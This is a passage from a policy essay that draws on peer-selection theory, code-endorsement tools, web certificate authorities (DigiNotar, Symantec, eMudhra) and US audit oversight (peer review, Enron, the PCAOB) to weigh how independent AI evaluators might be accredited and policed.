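With three members, the first fault is unavoidable. Suppose Ada nominates Bo, Bo nominates Cy and Cy nominates Ada, and the rule gives the prize to anyone nominated by both other members. If Ada nominated Cy instead, Cy would have two nominations and win, so Ada would lose. Her nomination cannot affect her own result, so she must also lose when she nominates Bo. By the same argument, Bo and Cy must lose too, so nobody wins.

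Much of this difficulty comes from the fixed number of places, which accreditation need not have. A rule that accredits any evaluator endorsed by three others is impartial, because an evaluator's endorsements of other people do not count towards its own total. The theorems matter more when places are scarce, for example if a developer will embed only a handful of evaluators.

### Few evaluators with many ties

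AI evaluators are easier to identify than Advogato's users were, because there are few of them and they are organisations with names, staff and legal registrations. A company registry identifies them as separate entities, roughly as Douceur's authority does for computers. Nobody could pass off 100 invented evaluators as established testers of frontier models, because clients would ask to meet them.

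Registration does not show who controls whom, though. A parent company and its subsidiary have separate entries, as do two nonprofits that depend on the same donor. If the rule requires three endorsements, three affiliated firms and one friend can meet it by endorsing one another, without creating any fake registrants. Before counting endorsements, someone has to look into ownership, funding and staff and decide which ones to treat as a single endorsement.

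Levien's limit on bad members is also less useful in a small field. Two bad accounts do little harm on a site with thousands of programmers, but one lenient evaluator among a dozen can do a lot, because any developer with something to hide could hire it.

Impartial rules are designed for members who care only about their own selection, but an evaluator may also want its affiliate to succeed. The rules also do not stop two members from trading votes. Suppose eight evaluators are split at random into two groups of four, and each group picks one winner from the other. Two evaluators in different groups cannot vote for themselves, but they can agree to vote for each other, which improves both their chances. A random split puts any given pair in different groups four times in seven.

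An organiser who knew about an alliance could put both members in the same group, where they could not vote for each other. This works with one or two alliances. But where evaluators share funders and exchange staff, grouping everyone who is connected could soon put nearly all of them in one group, leaving too few people outside it to judge them. The organiser would then need judges who are not candidates, such as government testers or academics. These judges could do the job well, but evaluators would no longer be choosing one another.

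Endorsements given as favours are also harder to detect than fakes. Two good evaluators who respect each other's work will endorse each other, and so will two mediocre ones who have agreed to do so. The pattern of endorsements is identical, so an observer would have to examine their work to tell the pairs apart.

### Endorsing people and endorsing work

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a system for endorsing people, in early 2026. AI tools had made it easy to send open-source projects code that looked plausible but was poor, and maintainers were losing time to it. Under Vouch, a project's maintainers keep a public list of contributors they vouch for, and a project can require newcomers to be on it before they submit code. Maintainers can also denounce a contributor, which PGP and Advogato had no direct way of doing. One project can draw on another's list, so both endorsements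 and unfair denunciations can spread between projects.

Each project's maintainers are its trust anchor, and they choose which other projects to rely on. But an entry in the list does not record what the person did well, so someone who earned it with careful corrections to a manual could use it to submit changes to security code.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, built cargo-vet, a tool that uses a narrower kind of endorsement. Programs in the language Rust often include hundreds of packages by outside authors, any of which could contain a flaw or malicious code. Cargo-vet checks whether someone the project trusts has audited each package. An audit entry names the auditor, the package, the exact version and the standard it met. One standard means the code is safe to run on a developer's own machine, and a stricter one means it is safe to put into a product. An auditor who has already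 approved one version can examine only the changes in the next.

Companies share this work by importing one another's audits. Mozilla and Google both publish theirs, and a project that imports Google's can use a package Google has audited without reading it again. Importing is limited to one step. If Mozilla imports Google's audits and a small company imports Mozilla's, the small company does not get Google's as well and has to decide for itself whether to add them. Mozilla's developers chose this limit because they wanted every trust relationship to be direct and easy to understand, and it prevents the long chains that are a weakness of PGP.

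An auditor can also record that a version fails a standard, and projects that import the auditor's list receive the warning. However, a project that first adopts cargo-vet normally exempts the packages it already uses, so it can pass the check while most of its outside code remains unaudited.

AI evaluators could endorse one another's work in the same way. One evaluator might state that another's test of whether a particular model helps with biological weapons was sound, and say nothing about the second evaluator's cybersecurity work or general reputation. A regulator could rely on that statement without deciding whether the second evaluator is trustworthy in every area. Affiliated evaluators could still trade such endorsements, but each would be a specific claim that a third party could later show to be wrong.

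The comparison is weakest on access. Anyone who doubts an imported Rust audit can read the same version of the package, but outsiders rarely have that kind of access to a frontier model. An auditor can review a new version of a package by reading the changed lines, but an evaluator often has to repeat the tests on a new version of an AI model, because the two versions differ in billions of numbers that nobody can read that way.

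## Website certificates: central authorities that failed and were policed

Phil Zimmermann expected central certifying authorities to suit companies and governments better than private users of PGP, but private users now depend on them to bank and shop online. A certificate authority confirms who controls a website and signs a certificate for it. Some authorities have failed badly despite passing their audits, and browser makers have done most of the expelling.

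### How a browser checks a website

A website's certificate ties the site's name, such as example.com, to a public key. The browser comes with a list of root certificates, called a root store, from authorities that its maker trusts. An authority usually uses its root key only to sign intermediate certificates, whose holders then sign certificates for websites. The browser follows the signatures up from the website's certificate. If they lead to a root on the list, and the name and dates are right, the page opens. Otherwise the user sees a warning.

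Browser makers choose the web's trust anchors, and users hardly ever change the list, whereas each PGP user chooses their own. To be listed, a certificate authority must pass regular audits by an outside firm, which may itself need accreditation. For example, the Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited BSI, which audits authorities in the Netherlands. A certificate authority is in a similar position to an AI evaluator because others act on its findings.

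The web has many certificate authorities, and almost any of them can vouch for any site. So can anyone who obtains an intermediate certificate, as Langley (2013) explained in *Further improving digital certificate security*. Google had discovered unauthorised certificates for its own sites, issued by an intermediate authority under ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. Google had not chosen ANSSI to vouch for it, and choosing a better authority would not have prevented this.

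MIT Technology Review's *Fake certificates reveal flaws in the Internet's security* put the number of trusted companies at about 650 in 2011. MK's *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system* gives roughly a hundred for 2026. Suppose each of a hundred authorities has a 1 per cent chance per year of a breach that lets someone forge certificates, and that breaches are independent. The chance of at least one breach in a year is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 650 authorities it is over 99 per cent. A browser accepts a signature from any authority on its list, so each added authority gives attackers another target, whereas a PGP user can require three signatures.

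### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for websites and government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the 2011 attack on it. An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers in June, reached the certificate servers' network on 1 July, and issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 fraudulent certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with the logs stored on them.

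DigiNotar's staff noticed the breach on 19 July, when they repaired an automatic check that had stopped working. They revoked the fraudulent certificates they found and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the problem, but they had missed one that was valid for any address ending in google.com. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) found that this certificate was not in the company's own records. Browsers could check with a DigiNotar server whether a certificate was still good, but the server returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognise.

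From 4 August an attacker used this certificate to get between Google and its users, as Charlie does in Zimmermann's example. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. People share addresses and use more than one, so 300,000 is only a rough estimate of the number of victims. The attacker could have read their email and collected their passwords.

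The discovery was partly luck. Google had built an extra check for its own sites into its Chrome browser. On 28 August, an Iranian user posted the resulting warning on a Google forum. Most sites had no such check. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike told MIT Technology Review that the unusual part was that anyone had noticed.

DigiNotar had known of the break-in for almost six weeks by then. On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in the company, and most of the browser makers that still trusted it did the same. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

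DigiNotar had passed its audits. In November 2010 PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that its management system met two European standards, in a certificate valid for three years, subject to yearly audits. *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* (Frantzen, 2011) reports that after the attack the Dutch telecoms regulator found that DigiNotar had breached one of those standards on quite a few points. Prins found a weak password, outdated software on the public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers his team examined. De Bruijn (2008) of PricewaterhouseCoopers had warned in an earlier report on DigiNotar that errors or fraud might go undetected.

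Schultze (2011), in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, asked on a public Mozilla mailing list whether Mozilla would keep accepting audits from DigiNotar's auditor. Kathleen Wilson replied for Mozilla that this had not yet been decided. Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, pointed out that the standard might have been too weak, DigiNotar might have hidden something, or the auditors might have done poor work. A former auditor on the list doubted that Mozilla could ever find out which, because only other auditors had the expertise and they would protect their profession. Lucas Adamski proposed a simpler rule, under which Mozilla would refuse an auditor's reports for six months after one of its clients was compromised, for a year after a second case, and permanently after a third. The rule would sometimes punish auditors who were only unlucky, but it would give all auditors a penalty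 to avoid. In 2016 Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited the Chinese authority WoSign while WoSign was breaking the rules.

### Public logs of every certificate

DigiNotar kept the only record of what it had issued, and the intruder could edit it. Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google specified in 2013, puts a record outside the authority's control. It works as follows:

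1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends the details to several public logs run by different organisations.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a fixed period, typically 24 hours.
3. The authority includes the timestamps in the certificate. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack them.
4. Each log adds the entry to a list that its operator can extend but cannot secretly alter.
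5. Anyone can download the list and search it for certificates that should not exist.

The fourth step depends on hashes, short fingerprints of data that change completely if the data changes at all. The log hashes every certificate, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash covers the whole list. The operator signs and publishes that final hash.

Suppose a log holds eight certificates and a browser maker wants proof that it includes the third. The operator supplies a proof of inclusion made up of three hashes: one for the fourth certificate, one for the first and second together, and one for the last four together. The browser maker combines these with the third certificate's own hash, and the result should match the published final hash. Each doubling of the list adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30. A similar proof shows that today's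 list contains all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. A dishonest operator could still show different lists to different people, so those who watch the logs need to compare the final hashes they received.

The logs do not stop an authority from issuing a false certificate or withdraw it afterwards, and an attacker can use it in the meantime. Usually only the site's owner can recognise the certificate as false, and the owner has to be checking the logs. In September 2025 it emerged that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, a service that the internet company Cloudflare runs to look up website addresses. Some had been in the public logs for more than a year, and Cloudflare admitted that its monitoring had missed them.

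*Mis-issued certificates for 1.1.1.1 DNS service pose a threat to the Internet* (2025) reports that Google and Mozilla said their browsers had never trusted these certificates. Apple did not trust Fina either. Microsoft did, which left Windows and Edge users exposed, according to the blog Unmitigated Risk.

### Expelling an authority

Browser makers have expelled a certificate authority about once every 15 months on average, seldom for outright fraud. Google (2015) removed CNNIC, a Chinese authority, for delegating its power to an organisation unfit to hold it, and called Certificate Transparency critical for preventing such failures.

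Symantec was a much larger authority, with more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates on the web in early 2015, by Google's count. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found improper Symantec certificates in the public logs. Google's engineers investigated and concluded that Symantec had let partner companies issue certificates without proper supervision, and that at least 30,000 were in doubt. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number of faulty certificates at 127. Google still withdrew its trust in Symantec's certificates in stages during 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

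Entrust lost its place in 2024 after years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. For example, it was slow to revoke certificates that broke the rules but posed little immediate danger. Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, called Google's decision firm but left open the possibility of reinstatement if Entrust could show real change.

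In May 2025 Google announced that it would remove Chunghwa Telecom, from Taiwan, and Netlock, from Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* requires an authority's value to Chrome's users to exceed the risk of keeping it. Google named no particular incident, but several were on the public record. Chunghwa had issued 247 certificates with incorrectly structured names, and Netlock had failed for over a year to disclose an intermediate certificate.

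The most recent case is eMudhra, an Indian company. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that eight of its intermediate keys were predictable enough for anyone to work out their secret halves. eMudhra blamed a script error and said it had found no evidence of misuse, according to the Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026). Its board decided within days to leave the business. Google had already blocked the affected website keys and removed one of eMudhra's two roots. It then restricted the other because eMudhra had not given convincing answers about how it handled its keys, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*.

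Google used the logs to make this last step easier on customers. Chrome still accepts eMudhra certificates whose earliest log timestamp is no later than 16 November 2026, so customers have until those certificates expire to switch to another authority. Chrome rejects newer certificates, and it relies on log timestamps because eMudhra could backdate a certificate but could not obtain an old timestamp from an independent log. DigiNotar's customers had no such grace period, and Dutch authorities took until November 2011 to replace most of its certificates while keeping public services running. The threat of expulsion is more believable when expulsion would cause less disruption, especially for an authority as large as Symantec.

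### Unelected power

Nobody elected the browser makers to police certificate authorities. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), the company acts "at its sole discretion". Chrome accounts for roughly two-thirds of web browsing, so an authority that Google rejects has little left to sell to public websites. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it is judging its competitors.

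Google's power extends well beyond punishing misconduct. In July 2026 it removed three DigiCert roots because it now requires roots that serve only websites, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026). On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave every authority using a common type of key until 15 March 2027 to stop relying on it for Chrome. Google may have had good security reasons for both decisions, but the authorities had no vote on either.

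Defenders of the system reply that browser makers answer to their users. A browser that accepts forged certificates endangers users, and one that blocks too many real sites annoys them, so its maker has reasons to avoid both. Users can switch browsers, and companies can override Google's list on their own machines. Authorities also help write the industry's baseline rules, from which Google cannot grant exemptions, and Google's *Moving Forward, Together* credits their feedback with shaping a limit on how long a root can stay on the list.

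I find this reply stronger on security than on fairness. Users suffer when a browser maker is too lenient, but hardly anyone would switch browsers because Google had treated a Hungarian certificate authority unfairly. Public reasons help here, since authorities file incident reports on Mozilla's open tracker and outsiders can compare cases.

Government lists of approved authorities, the obvious alternative, have problems too. The European Union keeps a list of authorities that may issue a special class of website certificate, and Fina was on it. Unmitigated Risk warns that a newer EU law could force browsers to accept the authorities on that list. Browser makers would then find it harder to expel an authority that a government still approved.

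### Who could do this for AI evaluators

DigiNotar's auditors had little to lose by being wrong. Browser makers policed certificate authorities better because they acted for the people at risk, could see the evidence, and could use a software update to make browsers reject an authority's certificates. No organisation has all three advantages in policing AI evaluators. AI developers are the wrong candidates for that role because they are in the same position as the websites being certified.

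Cloud companies are technically the closest equivalent to browsers, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google could refuse to host a model without a report from an evaluator they accept. But Google builds frontier models and all three have invested in companies that do, so they would be policing the evaluators of their own products and investments. Large public buyers, such as health services, have fewer conflicts of interest and could refuse reports from a discredited evaluator, although a developer could manage without some of these customers. Insurers would have good reason to be strict, since they would lose money by relying on careless evaluators, but they would have real power only if developers could not operate without insurance.

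Any of these would need better public records. An evaluator could log each evaluation when it begins, with the model version and scope, and later add a hash of the full report before the developer sees it. Outsiders could then tell if a report had vanished or changed without reading its confidential contents, but they could not tell whether its findings were right. A site owner can recognise a false certificate at once, and a researcher could prove that eMudhra's keys were weak by recovering them. But a mistaken finding that a model is safe might not come to light until the model had done harm.

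Threats to expel an AI evaluator would also be less credible. A website whose certificate authority is expelled can get a new certificate from another authority within hours, often automatically. But there are so few evaluators of frontier models that a buyer or insurer that needs a report next month may put up with a careless evaluator.

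## American accounting: from peer review to a central inspector

Like a certificate authority, an audit firm is chosen and paid by the party it vouches for, but it has to judge much more than who controls a website. It tests a company's records and gives an opinion on its accounts, which investors and lenders rely on without seeing the evidence. For about 25 years, American audit firms policed this work by reviewing one another. In 2002, after the energy trader Enron collapsed, Congress gave the job of policing public companies' auditors to a central inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

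### Firms reviewing firms

After a series of accounting scandals in the 1970s, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main association, set up a special section for firms that audited public companies. Members had to undergo a peer review every three years. Lennox and Pittman (*Auditing the auditors*, 2010) trace the programme partly to fear of stricter oversight, since Congress was considering an outside regulator much like today's PCAOB. By 2001 the section had about 1,200 member firms, which audited some 17,000 companies (Public Oversight Board, *Final Annual Report 2001*, 2002).

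A firm could ask the AICPA to appoint a review team, use an association of smaller firms, or choose another firm to review it. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 reviews issued between 1997 and 2003, of which 914 were by firms that the reviewed firm had chosen. The AICPA did not let two firms review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that had done so. The ban could not prevent longer circles, in which A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A.

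Reviewers looked mainly at a firm's quality controls, such as its procedures for staying independent of clients, training staff and supervising audits. They interviewed staff and read the working papers from a sample of audits. They gave an "unmodified" opinion if they found no serious weaknesses, though they might still list significant but less serious ones. They gave a "modified" opinion for serious weaknesses and an "adverse" opinion for very serious ones. The AICPA published the opinion, any letter of criticism and the firm's reply, but the opinions did not name the companies whose audits had problems.

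The five-member Public Oversight Board monitored this system. Its chairman in 2001, Charles Bowsher, had been a partner at the audit firm Arthur Andersen until 1981. The board's staff looked at every review. In the 2000–2001 review year, they visited the reviews of 48 smaller firms, read the full working papers for another 99, and read only the reports and selected papers for 221. But a committee of accountants ran the programme and decided what a criticised firm had to fix. When one firm with an adverse report from 1999 failed to make the changes it had agreed to, the section did not vote to expel it until December 2001.

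The Board depended on its members' dues, and in 2000 the members used this to resist its oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, had asked the Board to check whether the big firms were obeying the rules on independence. Weeks later the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations. In May the AICPA's section refused to pay for the checks. Melvin Laird, the Board's longest-serving member, called this "the worst incident in my 17 years". The firms then agreed to narrower checks, but by January 2002 they had not handed over documents that the Board had requested the previous July.

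*The Accounting Profession* (2002), by Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described further weaknesses. Self-regulators could not subpoena records or witnesses. They also could not keep their investigations confidential, which slowed inquiries into audits that had led to lawsuits. An expert panel had recommended that reviewers treat the Board, rather than the firm under review, as their client, but the AICPA refused.

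### Deloitte's review of Andersen

Enron, one of Arthur Andersen's largest clients, paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. Deloitte & Touche had reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems. When it reviewed Andersen again in 2001, it examined 240 audits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*.

Less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its findings, Enron announced that it would correct four years of audited accounts. Deloitte extended its review to include a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office, which had handled Enron and which Deloitte had not previously selected. It also checked Andersen's guidance and training on the types of transaction that Enron had misreported. But Deloitte did not examine the Enron audits themselves. Investors had sued Andersen over them, and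 the programme's rules normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit.

Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. A month later, its auditor, Andersen, announced that it had received an unmodified opinion in a peer review by Deloitte. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) lists Deloitte's criticisms of Andersen's documentation, its communication with clients' audit committees, and the letters in which a client's managers confirm what they have told the auditor. The Public Oversight Board's staff spent about 700 hours supervising the review and agreed with the result. Within days of the announcement, Andersen admitted that its employees had destroyed documents about Enron. A criminal conviction in June 2002 ended its business with public companies, and little of the firm remained when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

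Deloitte may have followed the rules. Its opinion covered Andersen's system of quality control, and the Board had always maintained that an unmodified opinion gave no assurance about any single audit. Still, Andersen's record had given reviewers reasons to examine that system closely. In June 2001 the firm had paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of the rubbish collector Waste Management. A reviewer who has to skip every audit in litigation will tend to skip the worst ones. An accreditor of AI evaluators would also tend to miss the worst evaluations if it could not examine those of models that later caused harm.

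Deloitte lost little by vouching for Andersen, and after Andersen collapsed, Deloitte took on some of its clients and staff. The Public Oversight Board's members voted to disband in January 2002, after the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new regulator without consulting them. They also cited the firms' refusal to provide money and documents.

Before the Board closed, it proposed a successor that would have kept some peer review. The new body's employees would inspect every firm that audited more than 100 public companies. Smaller firms would still be reviewed by other firms, but the new body would select the reviewers, pay them and receive their reports. This would have kept the practitioners' expertise but stopped firms from choosing friendly reviewers. Congress instead chose to have a central body's inspectors do all the reviews.

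### The PCAOB's powers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002, created the PCAOB as a private nonprofit under the SEC's supervision. Only two of its five board members may be certified public accountants. The SEC appoints all five and approves the PCAOB's budget and rules.

The PCAOB has power over accounting firms because any firm, American or foreign, must register with it to audit companies listed in the United States. A firm can no longer do this work if it loses its registration. The PCAOB also writes the auditing standards that registered firms must follow.

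The PCAOB's staff inspect firms every year if they have more than 100 public clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. They choose which audits to examine and read the working papers. Lennox and Pittman report that the fieldwork in early inspections typically lasted five months at the large firms and four days at the small ones. Inspectors cannot also work for an audit firm, though the PCAOB stressed that they had an average of 12 years' experience in public practice. Critics thought this rule gave up too much expertise, because peer reviewers were partners and managers who still did audits.

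The PCAOB can demand documents and testimony from a registered firm and punish it for refusing, whereas peer reviewers could only ask. It can also fine firms and individuals, bar people from audit work and revoke a firm's registration. The Act shields inspection and investigation records from civil lawsuits, which dealt with the confidentiality problem GAO described. A firm can therefore show the PCAOB a doubtful audit without giving the same evidence to investors who are suing it.

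Public companies fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee proportional to their market value, so audit firms cannot cut off its money as they did the Public Oversight Board's. That board's charter capped its funding at $5.2 million a year, at least initially, while the PCAOB's budget for 2026 is $362.1 million. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because prices have risen and the firms used to supply the reviewers, but the PCAOB can clearly afford to do far more scrutiny itself.

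### What clients learned from peer reviews

Critics had called peer review mutual back-scratching, and Hilary and Lennox tested whether its opinions were informative to clients. They counted how many public companies each reviewed firm gained and lost as clients in the following 12 months, excluding cases where the auditor had resigned. If the opinions gave clients no information, they should not have predicted these changes.

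| Opinion | Firms | Average change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, no weaknesses listed | 453 | +3.5% | 60 | 29 |
| Unmodified, weaknesses listed | 507 | −0.3% | 71 | 70 |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 2 | 12 |

The opinions did predict firms' gains and losses of clients, although three-quarters of the firms had no net change. The opinions probably caused some of these changes. They had no significant link with gains and losses in the 12 months before they came out, as they might have had if clients were just leaving firms already known to be bad. Clients also responded only to weaknesses that they could not have seen for themselves. However, a study of this kind cannot rule out the effect of other troubles that struck the same firms in the same year.

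The opinions were also somewhat related to audit quality. Firms with clean opinions were less likely to have clients whom the SEC had pursued over misleading accounts, but Hilary and Lennox could not tell whether these firms were better auditors or whether the SEC had used the opinions to decide whom to investigate.

These findings don't show that peer reviewers caught most of the bad firms. Reviewers gave only 4 per cent of firms a modified or adverse opinion, and a firm whose weaknesses they missed would count as clean in the data. Hilary and Lennox left out Andersen because it received its opinion as the Enron scandal was breaking, so their results exclude the programme's best-known miss.

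They did find signs of leniency. Reviewers gave harsher opinions to firms they competed with, meaning that both were national firms or had offices near each other. Reviewers seem more likely to have gone easy on other firms than to have sabotaged their rivals. Theorists of peer selection would suspect sabotage, because a reviewer gains when a rival loses clients, but reviewed firms could protest in a published letter if they thought a report was unfair, and Hilary and Lennox found no protests in any of the letters. If AI evaluators review one another, the organiser might do well to assign direct rivals and give the evaluator under review a public right of reply.

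Letting firms choose their own reviewers did more damage. Lennox and Pittman looked at 907 cases in which a firm had two reviews in a row. After a modified or adverse opinion, 18 of 26 firms (69 per cent) changed reviewer, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The sample of 26 is small, and some firms may have had innocent reasons for switching, but a reviewer who hoped for repeat business could see that criticism was risky. AI developers who choose their own evaluators create the same incentive.

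### What changed under the PCAOB

Clients seem to have learned less from PCAOB inspections than from peer reviews. Lennox and Pittman applied much the same test to 545 PCAOB reports issued by the end of 2007 and found no significant link between the weaknesses reported at a firm and its later gains or losses of clients. Among firms with several reported weaknesses, 34 per cent had a net loss of clients and 32 per cent had a net gain.

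They blame the way the PCAOB reports. Its inspectors list defects in particular audits but give the firm no overall grade, and large firms get longer lists partly because inspectors examine more of their work. The Act also requires the PCAOB to keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Clients had responded most to the grades and the assessments of quality controls in the old peer reviews.

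Secrecy may help, because a firm that can avoid publicity by fixing a problem has a strong reason to fix it. Inspections could therefore have improved audits even if clients did not respond to them. Lennox and Pittman also cite Gunny and Zhang's finding that when PCAOB inspectors reported breaches of accounting rules, the audit firm's clients tended to have less reliable earnings figures. Gunny and Zhang found no such link for peer reviews.

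The PCAOB used earlier peer reviews to identify the most doubtful firms and inspect them first. Among the inspected firms that had been peer reviewed, the share with a modified or adverse opinion therefore fell from 12 per cent in 2004 to 3 per cent in 2005 and to zero in the next two years. A new accreditor of AI evaluators could likewise use evaluators' opinions of one another to decide which to assess first, without letting those opinions determine who is accredited.

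Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 audit firms with fewer than 100 public clients left the market after the Act. The firms that left were worse than those that stayed, judged by their compliance with PCAOB rules and their peer review and inspection reports. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive, which weak auditors are often reluctant to do. These findings suggest that the prospect of inspection drove out bad firms, but they don't prove it. The Act imposed other costs at the same time, and a new auditor may be cautious simply because it does not know the client yet.

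Phillip Lamoreaux found a better comparison in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Foreign companies with shares listed in the United States must use registered auditors, but some governments did not let the PCAOB's inspectors in. Lamoreaux compared auditors in those countries with auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, so a lasting national difference is an unlikely explanation. But countries that admitted inspectors might have tightened their own rules around the same time, and all three measures are indirect signs of a good audit.

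Lamoreaux studied inspectors' access to auditors, not completed inspections, so his results suggest that auditors may behave better merely because an inspector could come. Getting access can take strong political pressure. China refused the PCAOB access for years and granted it in 2022 only after Congress had passed a law to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if the refusal continued. An international accreditor of AI evaluators would need a comparable threat, or would have to leave out some countries.

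*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, examines whether the inspection regime made investors trust company accounts more. If it did, share prices should move further when companies announce surprising profits. The regime reached companies at different times, depending on their auditors and on when their financial years ended, so the researchers could compare companies already under it with companies not yet under it. This helps to separate the regime's effect from that of reforms that reached every company at once. Once the regime applied, share prices reacted more strongly to surprising profits, and trading around annual report filings increased. But the study measures what investors believed, and they could have been too trusting. It also cannot separate the effect of the inspections from that of the penalties behind them.

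All three studies favour the PCAOB, and they are better evidence about the quality of audits than the research on clients' choices. None of them compares the PCAOB with a peer review programme that had the same money and legal powers. The old programme let firms choose their reviewers, could not compel evidence and depended on its members for funds, and Congress changed all of this at once. The studies are therefore strong evidence that the new system worked better than the old one, but weak evidence on whether inspectors have to be employees of a central body.

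### The KPMG leak

A central inspector can fail too, and the PCAOB's worst known failure was a leak by its own staff. The PCAOB normally keeps secret which audits it will examine, so that a firm cannot tidy up those files beforehand. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had been getting poor inspection results. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the inspectors had chosen. A second recruit later obtained more from a former colleague still at the PCAOB. Senior people at KPMG then had staff revisit the chosen audits and improve the paperwork.

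KPMG discovered the scheme in early 2017, reported it and dismissed those involved. In 2019 it admitted the facts and paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered its auditors' cheating on internal training exams. The SEC had already replaced the PCAOB's entire board.

Inspectors need to know how audits work, so many of them come from the big firms and may hope to go back. A body that oversees AI evaluators would have a worse conflict of interest because its field is so small. It could impose cooling-off periods and limit how many staff see each list of planned inspections, though that limit would slow the work.

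The case also shows how hard it is to expel a very large firm. After Andersen's collapse, only four firms could audit most of the biggest American companies. Without KPMG there would have been three, and some of those could not have audited a given client because they already did other work for it. The SEC fined KPMG and ordered it to review its controls, but let it keep auditing.

### Attempts to abolish the PCAOB

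The PCAOB's funding protects it from auditors, but it is still exposed to political pressure. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the SEC remove board members only for serious misconduct, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* says it is nothing new for the board to change with the administration.

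In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Donald Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a provision to abolish the PCAOB as a separate body. The provision would have moved the PCAOB's duties to the SEC within a year, according to Accounting Today's *House tax bill includes provision eliminating PCAOB*, and ended the fee on public companies. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, told senators that it had grave concerns and called the claimed federal budget saving a contrivance. Thomson Reuters reported that SEC staff were meanwhile preparing to take over standards and inspections.

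A Senate procedural ruling saved the PCAOB. The bill was moving under special rules that let it pass with a simple majority but restrict it to budget matters, and the Senate's nonpartisan referee decided that the provision to abolish the PCAOB did not qualify (Bramwell, *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*). Congress could still abolish the PCAOB through an ordinary law.

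The SEC has since shrunk the PCAOB. The board's 2026 budget is 9.4 per cent below the previous year's, and the fee on companies and brokers is down 18.4 per cent (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The SEC also cut the board chair's pay by 52 per cent and other members' pay by 42 per cent, CFO Dive reported, though the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the PCAOB's mission "remains crucial". Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reported that the workforce would shrink as well.

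The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from Ernst & Young, one of the firms he now oversees. By June 2026 he was planning to overhaul inspections and a new standard on quality control (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the PCAOB said it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The closure removes a voice inside the organisation for investors, whom the PCAOB exists to protect.

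In late 2026 the PCAOB is still inspecting and punishing auditors. In November it created five specialist enforcement units, including one for firms in the big global networks and one for international cases (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell 2026) reported in October that, according to PCAOB staff, audit quality had continued to improve in the 2025 inspections. Fewer reported defects could mean better audits or more lenient inspectors, and outsiders cannot easily tell which because they do not see the working papers. The 2025 inspections came before Logothetis's planned overhaul, so they are not evidence of its effects.

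Several proposals for a central accreditor of AI evaluators would copy the design of the PCAOB. That design has protected the PCAOB's income from the firms it inspects, but has left its leadership open to replacement whenever the administration changes. The House has also voted once already to abolish the PCAOB.

### Where peer review survives

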